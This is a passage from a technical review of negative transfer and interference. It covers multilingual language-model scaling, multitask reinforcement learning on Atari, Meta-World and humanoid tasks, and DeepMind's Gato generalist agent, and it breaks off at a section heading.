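Their *language transfer score* compares two models of the same size. A monolingual model trains on $d$ tokens of the target language $t$ and reaches a certain loss. A bilingual model trains on text that is half in the target language and half in a source language $s$, until it reaches the same loss on the target. If it needs $d_{\text{bi}}$ tokens in all, the score is

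$$\text{score}(s \to t) = \frac{2d - d_{\text{bi}}}{d}.$$

For the main results, both models have 2 billion parameters and $d$ is 42 billion tokens. A bilingual model that needs 84 billion tokens has trained on 42 billion in the target language, as many as the monolingual model, so its score is 0, meaning no transfer. One that needs 70 billion scores 14/42, or +0.33, and one that needs 100 billion scores −16/42, or −0.38.

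The zero point is set for a model with half its text in another language, so the score excludes the effect of dilution. In the +0.33 case, the bilingual model needed 35 billion target tokens instead of 42 billion, so 35 billion source tokens replaced 7 billion target tokens. In the −0.38 case, it needed 50 billion target tokens, 8 billion more than the monolingual model, so the source text slowed its learning of the target language.

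Most scores were negative or small. The average was −0.23 for pairs of languages that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, equivalent to needing about 94 billion and 100 billion tokens, respectively, instead of 84 billion. Sharing a language family also helped, but less than sharing a script. Transfer was clearly positive among Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, between Swedish and Norwegian, and between Indonesian and Malay. English was among the five best sources for 19 of 30 target languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Hebrew was among the five best for 11, although few other languages use its alphabet, so similarity explains only part of the transfer.

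Longpre and colleagues measured fewer than a hundred of these scores directly, all among ten widely used languages. To estimate the others, they fine-tuned a multilingual model on one language at a time and recorded how its loss on the rest changed. They then fitted a statistical model to predict transfer scores from those changes. It accounted for 85% of the variation in scores for measured pairs held out from the fitting, but those pairs included only the ten languages. The estimates for Urdu and Pashto, which were negative for every pairing with another language, are less certain.

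Transfer was often lopsided, as it was among Siboni and Rostami's question types. Across all language pairs, the scores from A to B and from B to A were almost uncorrelated (−0.11). Transfer was about equal in both directions between French and Spanish and between Russian and Ukrainian, but not between Chinese and Farsi.

It is also unclear why a common script helps. Longpre and colleagues suggest that languages with the same script can share word pieces. Chang and colleagues had earlier found that similar syntax mattered more. For target languages with little text, syntactic similarity accounted for 24.2% of the variation in performance, and adding shared vocabulary and geographical distance raised this to only 26.4%. But languages that are similar in one of these ways tend to be similar in the others, so how much each factor contributes is uncertain.

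Models that read text as images have no word pieces for languages to share. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026), adding languages in a familiar script to such models hurt the original languages about as much as adding languages in new scripts, as would be expected if a common script helps mainly through shared word pieces.

The scores improved steadily with model size. For pairs that interfered in small models, such as English with Chinese as the target, scores moved closer to zero in larger ones. Both models in each comparison are the same size, so this is better evidence that scale reduces interference than the 2019 results, in which large joint networks caught up with smaller baselines. However, scores got worse the longer the models trained.

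### Predicting the loss of a mixture

A model for many languages rarely has equal amounts of text in each. To predict its loss on one language, Longpre and colleagues keep the usual formula for model size and data but replace the number of training tokens with an effective number:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = S(D_t) + \sum_i \tau_i\, S(D_i) + \tau_{\text{other}}\, S(D_{\text{other}}).$$

Here $D_t$ is the text in the target language, $D_i$ the text in each of three languages that often appear alongside it, and $D_{\text{other}}$ everything else. The weights $\tau$ convert tokens of other languages into equivalent tokens of the target language, so at a weight of 0.2, five tokens count as one. The function $S$ counts repeated text less than new text.

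They tested the formula on held-out data. On new language mixtures, it explained 82% of the variation in loss, compared with 66% without separate weights for the three languages and 64% for a formula that used only the target language's text. For the largest models, the full formula explained 89%, while formulas based only on the target's text did worse than guessing the average loss. Loss therefore depends on which other languages are in the mixture, as well as how much text they add.

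### What it costs to add languages

A second formula describes what happens as the number of languages $K$ grows:

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D_t^{\beta}}.$$

With one language, this reduces to the formula Huang and colleagues started from. Here $L$ is the loss on one language for a model with $N$ parameters and $D_t$ training tokens in that language. The middle term is the capacity term, and the last is the data term.

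Longpre and colleagues fitted the two new exponents to models trained on up to 50 languages and found $\phi = 0.11$ and $\psi = -0.04$. The positive $\phi$ means the model does somewhat worse in each language when its parameters are shared with others. The negative $\psi$ means the model needs slightly less text in each language, because it learns something useful from the others.

Suppose a developer wants to cover four times as many languages without doing worse on any of them. If the number of parameters and the text per language stay the same, the capacity term grows by a factor of $4^{0.11}$, or about 1.16, and the data term shrinks by a factor of $4^{-0.04}$, or about 0.95. Using 1.4 times as many parameters and 32% less text per language brings both terms back to their old values with the least compute. Across four times as many languages, this takes 2.74 times as many tokens in total.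 Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rises by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.8.

Because loss falls very slowly with more data, a 5% drop in the data term is enough to allow 32% less text. The published figures imply that $\beta$ is about 0.15, so cutting the text by a third makes the data term only about 6% larger.

The developer could also train four separate models, each covering a quarter of the languages. The comparison below is calculated from the fitted formula, not measured in an experiment. The original model is set to 1 in each column.

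| Option | Training compute | Parameters used per request | Parameters stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Four separate models | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Sharing saves only about 4% of the training compute, but every request then runs through a model 40% larger, which soon cancels the saving if the model has many users. The shared model takes up much less storage and can handle text that mixes languages from different groups. With ten times as many languages, the formula gives a training saving of 7% and a model 1.75 times as large.

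The same formula can separate dilution from interference. Suppose the developer quadruples the number of languages but keeps the model's size and the total amount of text the same. Each language now has a quarter of its former text, which would increase the data term by about 23%, but transfer from the other languages reduces the increase to about 16%. The capacity term also grows by about 16%. If the original model used the least compute possible for its loss, its data term was about three times as large as its capacity term, so around three-quarters of the added loss comes from dilution that transfer did not offset, and the rest comes from limited capacity.

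Needing 1.4 times the parameters for four times the languages is also a much milder burden than Chang and colleagues expected from their small models. In theory, the need could grow even more slowly. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space of vectors in which a model represents text can meet two conditions of good multilingual structure if its capacity grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Trained models still showed a curse, whose size depended on the data, the compute and the method of evaluation. The proof also covers only the structure of that space, so it doesn't establish how many parameters a model needs for each language's own words and grammar.

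The fitted law has several limits. All the runs used text from one collection, and the runs used to fit the law gave every language an equal share of the training text, which developers of commercial models seldom do. The law does not account for repeated text, although many languages have so little text that training has to repeat it. It predicts loss, and a small difference in loss may not change reasoning or translation proportionally. No model had more than 8 billion parameters, so the law may not hold for the largest current systems.

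### More languages at no cost to English

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this account in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models with 3 billion parameters, each on 40 billion tokens of English and 60 billion tokens from 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 languages. When they sampled those languages in proportion to the available text, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages.

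The two results conflict less than they seem to, because English kept a 40% share throughout. In Huang and colleagues' theory, how well a task competes for capacity depends on its share of the examples. Dividing the other 60% among more languages leaves English features as valuable as before and makes most competing features less valuable, so English should suffer little, if at all. In the runs behind the scaling formula, by contrast, every added language reduced the share of all the others.

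Under natural sampling, the rarest languages contribute very little text, so going from 200 to 400 languages hardly changes the mixture. When Foroutan and colleagues gave rare languages more weight, the loss on English rose from 2.675 with 25 languages to 2.707 with 400. Benchmark scores fell from 43.2% to 42.1%, which was within the margin of error. The series starts at 25 languages, so it doesn't measure any harm to English from adding the first 24 other languages.

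Another of their experiments, with 30 languages and 1.1-billion-parameter models, separates dilution from conflict directly. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, the loss on the other languages stayed fairly stable until English made up about 40% of the text, then rose. When they instead fixed the other languages' text at 90 billion tokens and added English on top, English could make up 60% of the 225 billion tokens without noticeably harming performance in the other languages. The harm in the first case therefore came from having less text in those languages. Models with 3 billion parameters behaved similarly.

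They also tried introducing the languages in stages, starting with English alone or with four major languages. Whenever they added new languages, the loss on the earlier ones rose for a while and then recovered. By the end of training, the order had made almost no difference to the languages other than English. English did better when it came first, but mostly because the model had then trained on more English text.

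Fixing the amount of text per language does not always prevent harm. In the image-reading models, too, each language kept the same data and compute, yet adding languages lowered scores on the original four languages on all five benchmarks. The joint model that won was again a larger one. It made up the loss and beat every smaller model, including the English-only model on English.

### Starting from a multilingual model

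Someone who needs a model for only one language can train a new model on that language or fine-tune an existing multilingual model. Longpre and colleagues compared the two approaches in eight languages, using models with 2 billion parameters. The multilingual model was pretrained on about 1 trillion tokens in 420 languages, with 5% of the text in English and about 1.4% in each of the other major languages.

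The fine-tuned model was ahead at first, but the new model overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. These figures exclude the training of the multilingual model, which is reasonable if that model is freely available or if its developer can spread the training compute over many languages.

Few languages have enough text to reach that point without repetition. MADLAD-400 contains 2.8 trillion tokens of English, 705 billion of Russian and 363 billion of French, but only 125 billion of Chinese and 7.9 billion of Hindi. To reach even 144 billion tokens, a new Hindi model would have to train on the Hindi text about 18 times.

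Longpre and colleagues do not explain the crossover. By then, the fine-tuned model had been training on a single language for a long time, so current competition from other languages can't be the direct cause. The earlier training may have left its weights in a state that is hard to improve, which would matter to anyone who builds specialized models from general ones. Multilingual models that have trained for longer, or on a different mixture, could cross over at a different point.

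### Separate parts for separate languages

Developers can give each language some parameters of its own instead of enlarging the whole network. Pfeiffer and colleagues did this in X-MOD, a model whose languages share about 270 million parameters. Each layer also contains a small module for every language, totaling about 7 million parameters per language across all layers. When the model processes a Finnish sentence, it uses only the shared parameters and the Finnish modules.

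A 60-language version of X-MOD has about 690 million parameters but uses only about 277 million for any one sentence, so adding languages does not slow it down. It was compared with an ordinary model that had a single set of modules of the same size, shared by all the languages. As the number of languages grew, the ordinary model became worse at predicting text, while X-MOD stayed about as good and even improved in some languages. This is good evidence that the languages had been competing for parameters, since both models did the same amount of computation per sentence.

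The modules also let X-MOD transfer a skill from one language to another. To teach it a task such as answering questions, Pfeiffer and colleagues fine-tuned the shared parameters on English examples and left the modules unchanged. They then swapped the English modules for those of another language. To add a new language, they trained new modules and a new vocabulary while freezing everything else, so performance on the existing languages could not drop. Earlier researchers had added modules to trained multilingual models. Pfeiffer and colleagues included them from the start because, they argue, interference had already harmed those earlier models before the modules were added.

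Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models*, took separation further by training expert models on subsets of the languages. This keeps languages in different experts from competing for parameters during expert training, but it also prevents transfer between them, so the choice of subsets matters. The transfer scores suggest grouping Spanish with Catalan and Portuguese, and that a rare language might do better with English than with a related language that has just as little text.

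Some developers prefer to cover fewer languages. *TabiBERT* (2025), which introduces a model for Turkish, cites the curse as a reason to build models for one language or a group of related ones.

The case for limiting the number of languages is strongest in small models. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studies compact models that convert informal spelling to standard spelling. Most languages did best when the model was trained on one to four languages, and some did best alone. Training on all twelve was worse on average than training on fewer.

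The two languages that differed most from the others did best with more partner languages, although one might expect unusual languages to do better with fewer. The best predictor of how many partners suited a language was how well it did alone, and weaker languages tended to benefit from more partners. This pattern could be due to chance, since only ten languages were compared. All the models were the same size. A larger model could probably handle more languages before its performance declined, but the experiments did not test that.

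## Interference in multitask reinforcement learning

In multitask reinforcement learning, unlike in multilingual modeling, the loss differs between tasks and the data is collected during training. An *agent* observes the state of an environment, such as an Atari game, and chooses actions, some of which earn a *reward*. It learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, to maximize its *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. Many agents consist of two networks. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* estimates their *value*, or expected return. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, training makes the actor more likely to repeat it.

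### Rewards on different scales

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* that the size of each update grows in proportion to the returns. When they trained one agent on 57 Atari games, its average return passed 2,500 in *Crazy Climber* but never rose above 15 in *Bowling*. Other things being equal, the same percentage error by the critic produces an update more than 160 times as large in *Crazy Climber* as in *Bowling*, so the shared weights mostly follow the gradient of the game with the larger returns.

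Researchers had often dealt with differences in reward scale between games by clipping every reward to a small fixed range. Clipping changes the goal, since a large reward may then count no more than a small one. It also leaves returns unequal when one game gives rewards more often than another. Programmers also can't choose the right scale for each game beforehand, because returns grow as the agent improves, in some games by several orders of magnitude.

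PopArt adjusts the scale during training. For each game $i$, it keeps a running mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the returns $G$, and trains the agent on

$$\frac{G - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Whenever these statistics change, PopArt also rescales the critic's last layer so that its predictions stay the same when converted back into points. Otherwise, each change of scale would distort the predictions the critic had already learned to make.

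Hessel and colleagues added PopArt to IMPALA, an agent that collects experience from many copies of the games in parallel. The table gives the median score over the 57 games, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%.

| Rewards during training | IMPALA | IMPALA with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Original | 0.3% | 107.0% |

With the original rewards, plain IMPALA learned nothing on at least half the games. Adding PopArt, with its rescaling, fixed this, so most of the failure came from the reward scales rather than a lack of capacity. PopArt also gives the critic a separate output for each game, but an agent with those outputs and no rescaling did slightly worse than plain IMPALA.

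The joint agent also did better than 57 separate agents trained with DQN, an older single-game method, on the same total number of frames. The agents differed in algorithm as well as in tasks, so this comparison can't show whether learning the games together helped or hurt. Unequal reward scales were also Kurin and colleagues' main explanation for the early failures of joint training on Meta-World.

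### A task learned early can hold back the rest

An agent's behaviour determines what data it trains on, so if it plays one game badly, it rarely reaches the situations from which it could learn to play better. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) showed in *Ray Interference* how this feedback combines with gradient conflict to make an agent learn its tasks one at a time, with long plateaus in between.

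Their smallest example has two situations and two buttons. The first button is correct in the first situation and the second in the second, and a correct choice earns a reward of 1. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of choosing correctly in each. The policy has one weight for each situation and one shared weight, which represents a general preference for the first button. The two tasks pull the shared weight in opposite directions, so the cosine between their gradients is always −0.5. Write $v_k$ for $J_k(1-J_k)$, which is largest at a success rate of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. With very small steps, the first task improves at the rate

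$$\dot J_1 = 2v_1^2 - v_1 v_2,$$

and the second at the same rate with $v_1$ and $v_2$ exchanged. The first term is the task's own learning, and the second is the harm from the other task. A task's own learning is very slow when $J$ is close to 0, because the agent learns only from the attempts that happen to earn a reward.

Suppose the agent starts with a success rate of 50% on the first task and 2% on the second. Learning on the second task adds 0.0008 to the rate of change of its success rate and the conflict subtracts 0.0049, so the second task gets worse while the first improves. Solving the equations numerically shows that the second task's success rate drops to about 0.3% before it recovers. It takes roughly 14 times as long to reach 50% as it would with its own network.

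Both tasks eventually reach 100%, so sharing the network slows learning without reducing final performance. But a researcher whose training budget ran out during the plateau would record severe negative transfer.

The plateau occurs only when the gradients conflict and the agent learns from data it generates itself. If a teacher supplies the correct button every time, the cosine is still −0.5, but the factor $J(1-J)$ in each gradient becomes $1-J$. At a success rate of 2%, that factor is 0.98 instead of 0.02, so the agent learns its weakest task fastest. Schaul and colleagues also removed the plateaus by giving each task its own network, and by letting the agent choose buttons at random while it collected data.

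With eight situations instead of two, the agent typically learned a few together and then the rest one by one, and each plateau was exponentially longer than the one before. One proposed explanation, which resembles Huang and colleagues' update-and-forget loop, is that a step toward the last task disturbs the tasks already learned, whose gradients then undo most of that step.

Giving every task the same number of steps does not prevent this interference, because rewarded experience is the scarce resource. Its importance in large networks is less clear. Schaul and colleagues had exact results only for the button problem, and they acknowledged that plateaus are far from universal in deep reinforcement learning, even in complex environments.

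### Moving targets and lost plasticity

The critic learns partly from its own estimates. In *temporal-difference learning*, the target for one state is the reward received plus the discounted value that the critic assigns to the next state. If the reward is 1, the discount factor 0.9 and the next state's estimated value 8, the target is 8.2. If an update for another task raises that estimate to 10, the target becomes 10, although nothing in the environment has changed. Interference can therefore corrupt a task's training targets as well as its predictions, whereas in translation or image labelling the correct answers stay fixed during training.

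Moving targets also contribute to a loss of *plasticity*, a network's ability to keep learning. Todorov, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) review earlier work in *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* and name unstable targets as the main suspected cause. A common symptom is a growing share of *dormant neurons*, which produce almost no output whatever the input. A multitask agent may only begin to earn rewards on its hardest tasks late in training, when the network has become less able to learn them.

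### Copying single-game experts

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by training a separate expert for each game and then using *distillation*, in which one network learns to reproduce another's output probabilities. Hessel and colleagues list two well-known examples. Actor-Mimic (2015) trains one network to imitate finished Atari experts. Distral (2017) instead trains the task policies and a shared policy together, drawing each task policy toward the shared one.

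Distillation trains one network to copy finished experts, so its targets are fixed, and action probabilities are on the same scale in every game. Schaul and colleagues therefore recommend it as a general way to stop an agent's early successes from determining what data it collects later. But it still requires training every expert first. A successful copy also shows only that one network can hold all the policies, not that the network could have learned them together or that learning one task would have helped with another.

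### Meta-World and the plain wide network

Researchers often test multitask agents on Meta-World, the collection of robot-arm tasks on which Yu and colleagues tried gradient surgery. Its MT10 and MT50 benchmarks have 10 and 50 tasks. All the tasks use the same format for observations and actions, and the usual score is the average success rate.

Several groups designed networks to limit interference on these tasks. Soft Modularization routes each task through its own mix of modules. PaCo builds each task's weights by combining shared sets of parameters in task-specific proportions. MOORE combines several expert subnetworks and forces their outputs to differ. These designs usually have more parameters, which could improve performance on their own.

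McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, tested this by widening a plain network with three hidden layers until it had about as many parameters as each of these designs, but never more. They ran every experiment with 10 random seeds and 2 million steps per task, for a total of 20 million steps on MT10 and 100 million on MT50. The plain network matched or beat the special designs. Widening it further improved its performance, but by less and less.

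The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the specialized architectures. To isolate the effect of architecture, McLean and colleagues left out extra training techniques from Soft Modularization and PaCo. Their version of MOORE reached 83.2% on MT10, compared with a published 88.7%. Its MT50 score was within a percentage point of the published figure, so that result is more reliable.

They also varied the widths of the actor and critic separately on MT10. Starting from a width of 1,024 for both, shrinking the actor to 400 or 200 made little difference, but shrinking the critic substantially reduced performance. This is probably because the critic has to estimate returns for every task, and temporal-difference learning trains it on moving targets.

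Wider networks had more dormant neurons on MT10, up to the largest width of 4,096, but almost none on MT50. Results on an intermediate set of 25 tasks also suggested that neurons in large networks stay active if the networks have enough tasks to learn. McLean and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the number of tasks along with model size. But success rates on MT10 rose with width despite the dormant neurons, and the researchers did not test whether the networks had become worse at learning a new task.

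More importantly for negative transfer, this study includes no single-task agents for comparison. It shows that widening the network is at least as good a remedy as a special architecture, but not how much harm remains after either. Sharing also works easily in Meta-World because the tasks are short and similar, and they reward partial progress often enough that even a weak agent has something to learn from.

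### Removing weights can help too

Todorov and colleagues improved multitask agents by making them sparser. One of their methods gradually deletes the weights closest to zero during training. Another keeps a small, fixed number of connections and repeatedly replaces some of them. They cite earlier studies to argue that larger models do not reliably do better in multitask reinforcement learning.

Most of the tests used MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds with sparse rewards. On five tasks, gradual pruning raised the score of an ordinary shared network from 0.65 to 0.81, out of a maximum of 1. Both sparse versions also beat a set of single-task agents. The benefit of sparsity depends on the network, since pruning made almost no difference to MOORE and rewiring lowered its score from 0.84 to 0.78.

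Their one experiment on Meta-World fits well with McLean and colleagues' results. On MT10, the full network succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 75% when both the actor and the critic were pruned and 81% when only the actor was pruned (95% confidence interval 77% to 83%). A large critic is compatible with a sparse actor, since the actor had needed little capacity.

The MiniGrid tests also cast doubt on dormant neurons as a measure of plasticity. With *layer normalisation*, which keeps the outputs of each layer on a standard scale, the shared network had very few dormant neurons but its worst scores, from 0.28 to 0.38. Its neurons were active but represented too few distinct features. The low dormancy on MT50 is encouraging, but it is therefore weaker evidence of healthy learning than it appears.

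### When the joint agent beats the specialists

Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) provide the missing comparison with specialists in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*. Their experiments cover 283 tasks, including Meta-World, Atari games and HumanoidBench, in which a simulated humanoid robot has to walk, climb stairs or clear hurdles. They trained a large critic to predict a probability for each of many ranges of return, after dividing each task's rewards by the largest return seen so far. They also gave the network a learned vector that identifies the current task.

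The joint agents matched or outperformed specialists trained by the same method. On 20 difficult humanoid tasks, the joint agent reached the final performance of the best single-task method with about a fortieth as many weight updates. It took the same number of environment steps on each task as that task's specialist, so its advantage came from the other tasks' data, and transfer was positive on average.

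Model size affected whether transfer helped or hurt, as well as how much. On nine humanoid tasks, specialists trained on one task each stopped improving at about 64 million parameters, while the joint agent trained on all nine was still improving beyond 250 million. A joint agent with a separate output section for each task outperformed the specialists only above a certain size. The same experiment at smaller sizes would have been evidence for training the tasks separately.

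Gradient conflicts also became less frequent as the networks grew. Nauman and colleagues counted how often the dot product between gradients was negative. For random vectors, this happens half the time in any number of dimensions, so their tendency to be closer to perpendicular in larger networks cannot explain the decline, as it might in Huang and colleagues' language models. But conflicts also declined in single-task agents, so some of the change is unrelated to interference between tasks.

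### Why the results on size disagree

Nauman and colleagues found that enlarging a plain critic made it worse on HumanoidBench, whereas McLean and colleagues found that enlarging one improved their agents on Meta-World. Both groups built on Soft Actor-Critic. The humanoid is harder to control than Meta-World's robot arm, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Plain critics got worse with size even when trained on a single humanoid task, so interference between tasks cannot be the main cause of the decline. A critic that becomes unstable as it grows needs a better training method regardless of how many tasks it learns.

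Results on layer normalisation also appear to conflict, since it is part of Nauman and colleagues' successful critic but did badly in Todorov and colleagues' grid worlds. The grid-world agents used PPO, which trains on fresh experience from the current policy, while Nauman and colleagues used Soft Actor-Critic, which reuses stored experience. The networks also differed, so neither result establishes whether normalisation helps multitask agents in general.

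Some researchers have tried to give the network better training signals instead of more parameters. A *world model* learns to predict what will happen after an action, so it can learn even when there is no reward. In *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2025) pretrained a world model called Newt on demonstrations, then trained it on 200 control tasks together through its own interaction with them. They report better performance and data efficiency than several strong baselines.

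Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that the benefit of such models comes from planning with them. Their agent, MR.Q, learns to predict future states and rewards but uses the predictions only to shape its internal representation. It matched or beat Newt in all ten groups of tasks. Most of these runs lasted 10 million steps, compared with 100 million in earlier work, so the results mainly reflect how quickly the agents learn. MR.Q also did better in longer runs of up to 50 million steps.

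Yet a simpler agent without any learned representation matched or beat Newt in all four groups where it was tested, which means that much of MR.Q's lead over Newt can't be due to prediction. MR.Q's wins over this simpler agent in three of those four groups are better evidence that prediction helps. In a separate single-task test, enlarging a standard agent brought little or no benefit, while adding predictions improved it at every size.

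*Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) describes a multitask world model with only 16 million parameters and reports that it is more sample-efficient on HumanoidBench than competing methods, including Nauman and colleagues' agent. Both agents were tested on the same benchmark, so the disagreement about how many parameters an agent needs comes from the training method. A network that learns only from rewards may need extra capacity to make up for a weak training signal.

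### Tasks with less in common

Task similarity may matter more than any of these design choices. Nauman and colleagues found that tasks for the same robot body usually helped each other. On three humanoid tasks, performance rose as they increased the total number of training tasks from three to six and then nine, especially in the largest networks. When they mixed different bodies, the tasks sometimes helped each other; when they did not, the agent still learned, but slightly more slowly. They say their results do not yet explain when tasks will help each other.

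Atari games have less in common with each other than most robot tasks do, since they look different and follow different rules. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) compares ScaleZero, a single agent trained on 26 of these games, with 26 single-game agents. ScaleZero sends its inputs through different expert subnetworks, which is meant to preserve plasticity. It had a higher mean score than the single-game agents but a lower median. A few very high scores can raise a mean, so joint training may have produced large gains on some games and losses on many others.

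## Gato and later generalist agents

DeepMind researchers trained a single network, Gato, on Atari games, robot control and English text, which have little in common. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna et al., 2022) also reports results for models trained on narrower data, which give some idea of where such a mixture helps and where it harms.

Gato learned its control tasks by imitation. Reed and colleagues recorded the behaviour of other agents, such as a separate reinforcement-learning agent for each Atari game, and trained Gato to choose the same actions. Like distillation, imitation avoids unequal reward scales and moving targets, so neither can explain why Gato does badly on some tasks.

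### Turning everything into tokens

Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, with about 1.2 billion parameters. It takes in a sequence of up to 1,024 tokens and predicts the next one. Reed and colleagues extended the tokens of language models to other kinds of data:

| Data | Conversion | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Split into word pieces | A number from 0 to 31,999 |
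| Button presses and other discrete values | Used as they are | A number from 0 to 1,023 |
| Joint torques and other continuous values | Scaled to between −1 and 1, then sorted into 1,024 equal bins | A number from 32,000 to 33,023 |
| Images | Cut into squares of 16 by 16 pixels | A vector for each square, computed by a small image network |

A torque of 0.25, for example, falls in bin 640 and becomes token 32,640. Button presses share token numbers with some word pieces, so a number's meaning depends on its context.

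In control tasks, tokens are ordered by time. Each time step consists of the agent's observation, a separator, and its action. An 80-by-64-pixel image is divided into 20 squares, so a step with one such image and one button press takes 22 tokens, and about 46 steps fit into a sequence. Some images need more than 100 tokens, which leaves room for only a few steps.

For a sequence of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_L$, the training loss is

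$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l \log p(s_l \mid s_1, \dots, s_{l-1}),$$

where $m_l$ is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. Gato therefore learns to predict words and actions but not images or joint positions. In games and simulations, it produces the tokens of an action one at a time, but on the real robot arm it produces them all at once to save time. A program converts them back into a button press or a set of torques, carries out the action, and adds the next observation to the sequence.

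Gato's input does not include a task label. To indicate the task, a quarter of the training sequences begin with part of another recording of the same task, and control tests begin with a successful demonstration.

### Scores on the training tasks

Reed and colleagues trained Gato on 604 tasks, apparently 596 control tasks and eight collections of text and images. They scored Gato on each control task using a scale where random play gets 0% and the expert that supplied the training recordings gets 100%. Gato passed 50% on more than 450 tasks.

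That count depends heavily on one domain. DM Lab, a set of three-dimensional worlds seen through the agent's eyes, supplied 254 of the tasks, and most of its levels use nearly the same map every time. Scores varied widely between domains:

| Domain | Tasks | Share of training samples | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world) | 46 | 9.1% | 93.2% |
| DM Lab | 254 | 9.4% | 91.4% |
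| Meta-World | 45 | 9.0% | 87.0% |
| Control Suite (simulated bodies), from joint positions | 30 | 4.6% | 63.6% |
| Atari, main set | 51 | 9.5% | 30.9% |
| Control Suite, from images | 28 | 7.1% | 26.3% |

Many of the Atari experts play far better than people, so a low score on this scale can still be good by human standards. Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 of the 51 games.

### The specialists

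Reed and colleagues also trained a model of the same size and design on Atari alone. It beat the average human on 44 games. On the other seven, the experts whose recorded play it learned from also scored below the human average, so by this measure the model did as well as its data allowed.

Another specialist, with only 79 million parameters, learned all 50 Meta-World tasks and succeeded in 96.6% of attempts. Gato's 87.0% is its score relative to an expert's, not its success rate, so the two figures are not comparable. The two models also trained on different recordings, and only Gato had access to the physics simulator's internal state. Still, the result shows that a network one-fifteenth of Gato's size has enough capacity for every Meta-World task when trained on nothing else.

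The Atari result is the better evidence of harm, since both models had the same number of parameters and learned by imitation. But they probably had very different amounts of Atari training. The appendix gives one schedule for all models, 1 million steps with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, and mentions no other length for the specialists. On that schedule, the Atari specialist would have trained on about 524 billion tokens of Atari play. The main Atari set made up 9.5% of Gato's samples, or about 50 billion tokens. The specialist would then have had more than ten times as much training on these games, so dilution could account for some or all of its lead.

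One could test this by stopping the specialist after 95,000 steps, when it has had as much training on these games as Gato. If it still beat the average human on 44 games, Gato's other tasks must have interfered. If it did so on only 23, dilution would be enough to explain the gap. Reed and colleagues did not report such a run.

Dilution is perhaps less likely than the 9.5% share suggests. The main Atari set contained only about 1.26 billion tokens, so Gato had already gone through it about 40 times, and a larger share would only have repeated the same recordings more often. Gato also trained on a second set of Atari games, which may have made up for some of the lost practice. Each main Atari game got nearly the same share of training as each Meta-World task, a little under 0.2%, yet Gato's scores on the two sets were far apart. This gap doesn't rule out dilution, because a harder task may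 need more training steps.

Reed and colleagues thought Gato might close the gap with more capacity, or by learning from the recorded rewards as well as the actions. They had kept it small so that it could control a real robot arm 20 times a second, and even then it slightly overran the time limit. When they compared networks of 79 million, 364 million and 1.2 billion parameters after equal amounts of training, the average score rose clearly with size.

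One would also expect this from Huang and colleagues' theory, in which a wider network has room for the weaker features of every task. But a larger network might be better at everything, and without specialists of each size, one cannot tell whether the gap between generalist and specialist was shrinking. Where a time limit fixes the network's size, as it did when Gato controlled a robot, the generalist should be compared with a specialist of the same size.

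### Four tasks that Gato had not trained on

Reed and colleagues ran a more controlled test of transfer with the 364-million-parameter version. They removed four tasks from the training data and pretrained one network on everything else, one on other tasks from the same domain, and one on text and images only. They then fine-tuned each network on recordings of one held-out task, using between 1 and 1,000 episodes. For comparison, they trained a network from scratch on the same recordings.

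| Held-out task | All data compared with same-domain data | Text and images compared with no pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart (Control Suite) | All data better | No benefit |
| Assembly with a robot arm (Meta-World) | All data better, by a smaller margin | Harm |
| Collecting apples in the right order (DM Lab) | No visible difference, since same-domain data was enough to approach the maximum score | Benefit |
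| Boxing (Atari) | Both worse than no pretraining | Harm |

This design fits Wang and colleagues' definition of negative transfer well, because only the source data changes while the learning algorithm and target data stay the same. Pretraining on all the data worked best for the cart and assembly tasks, even though it left less training for the most closely related tasks. Pretraining on text and images alone did not help with either task, so the benefit probably came from other control tasks.

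Of the four tasks, only the apple task benefited from text and images alone. Reed and colleagues suggest that DM Lab's simulated scenes look natural enough for a network to reuse what it learned from captioned photographs.

On boxing, even pretraining on other Atari games gave worse results than no pretraining. Reed and colleagues suspect that the game looks too different from the rest of the data. They cite Rusu and colleagues (2016), who found transfer between Atari games difficult because the games differ in appearance, controls and strategy. But a network can in principle overwrite features it doesn't need, so unfamiliar images explain a lack of benefit more easily than they explain harm.

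The fine-tuning settings don't seem to have favoured the untrained network. The step size was constant, at only a twentieth of the pretraining maximum, and small steps usually suit a network that has already learned something useful. Pretraining may have made the weights harder to adapt. Longpre and colleagues' multilingual models, which newly trained single-language models eventually overtook, might have had a similar problem. But the result comes from a single Atari game, boxing, and may not apply to others.

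### Stacking blue on green

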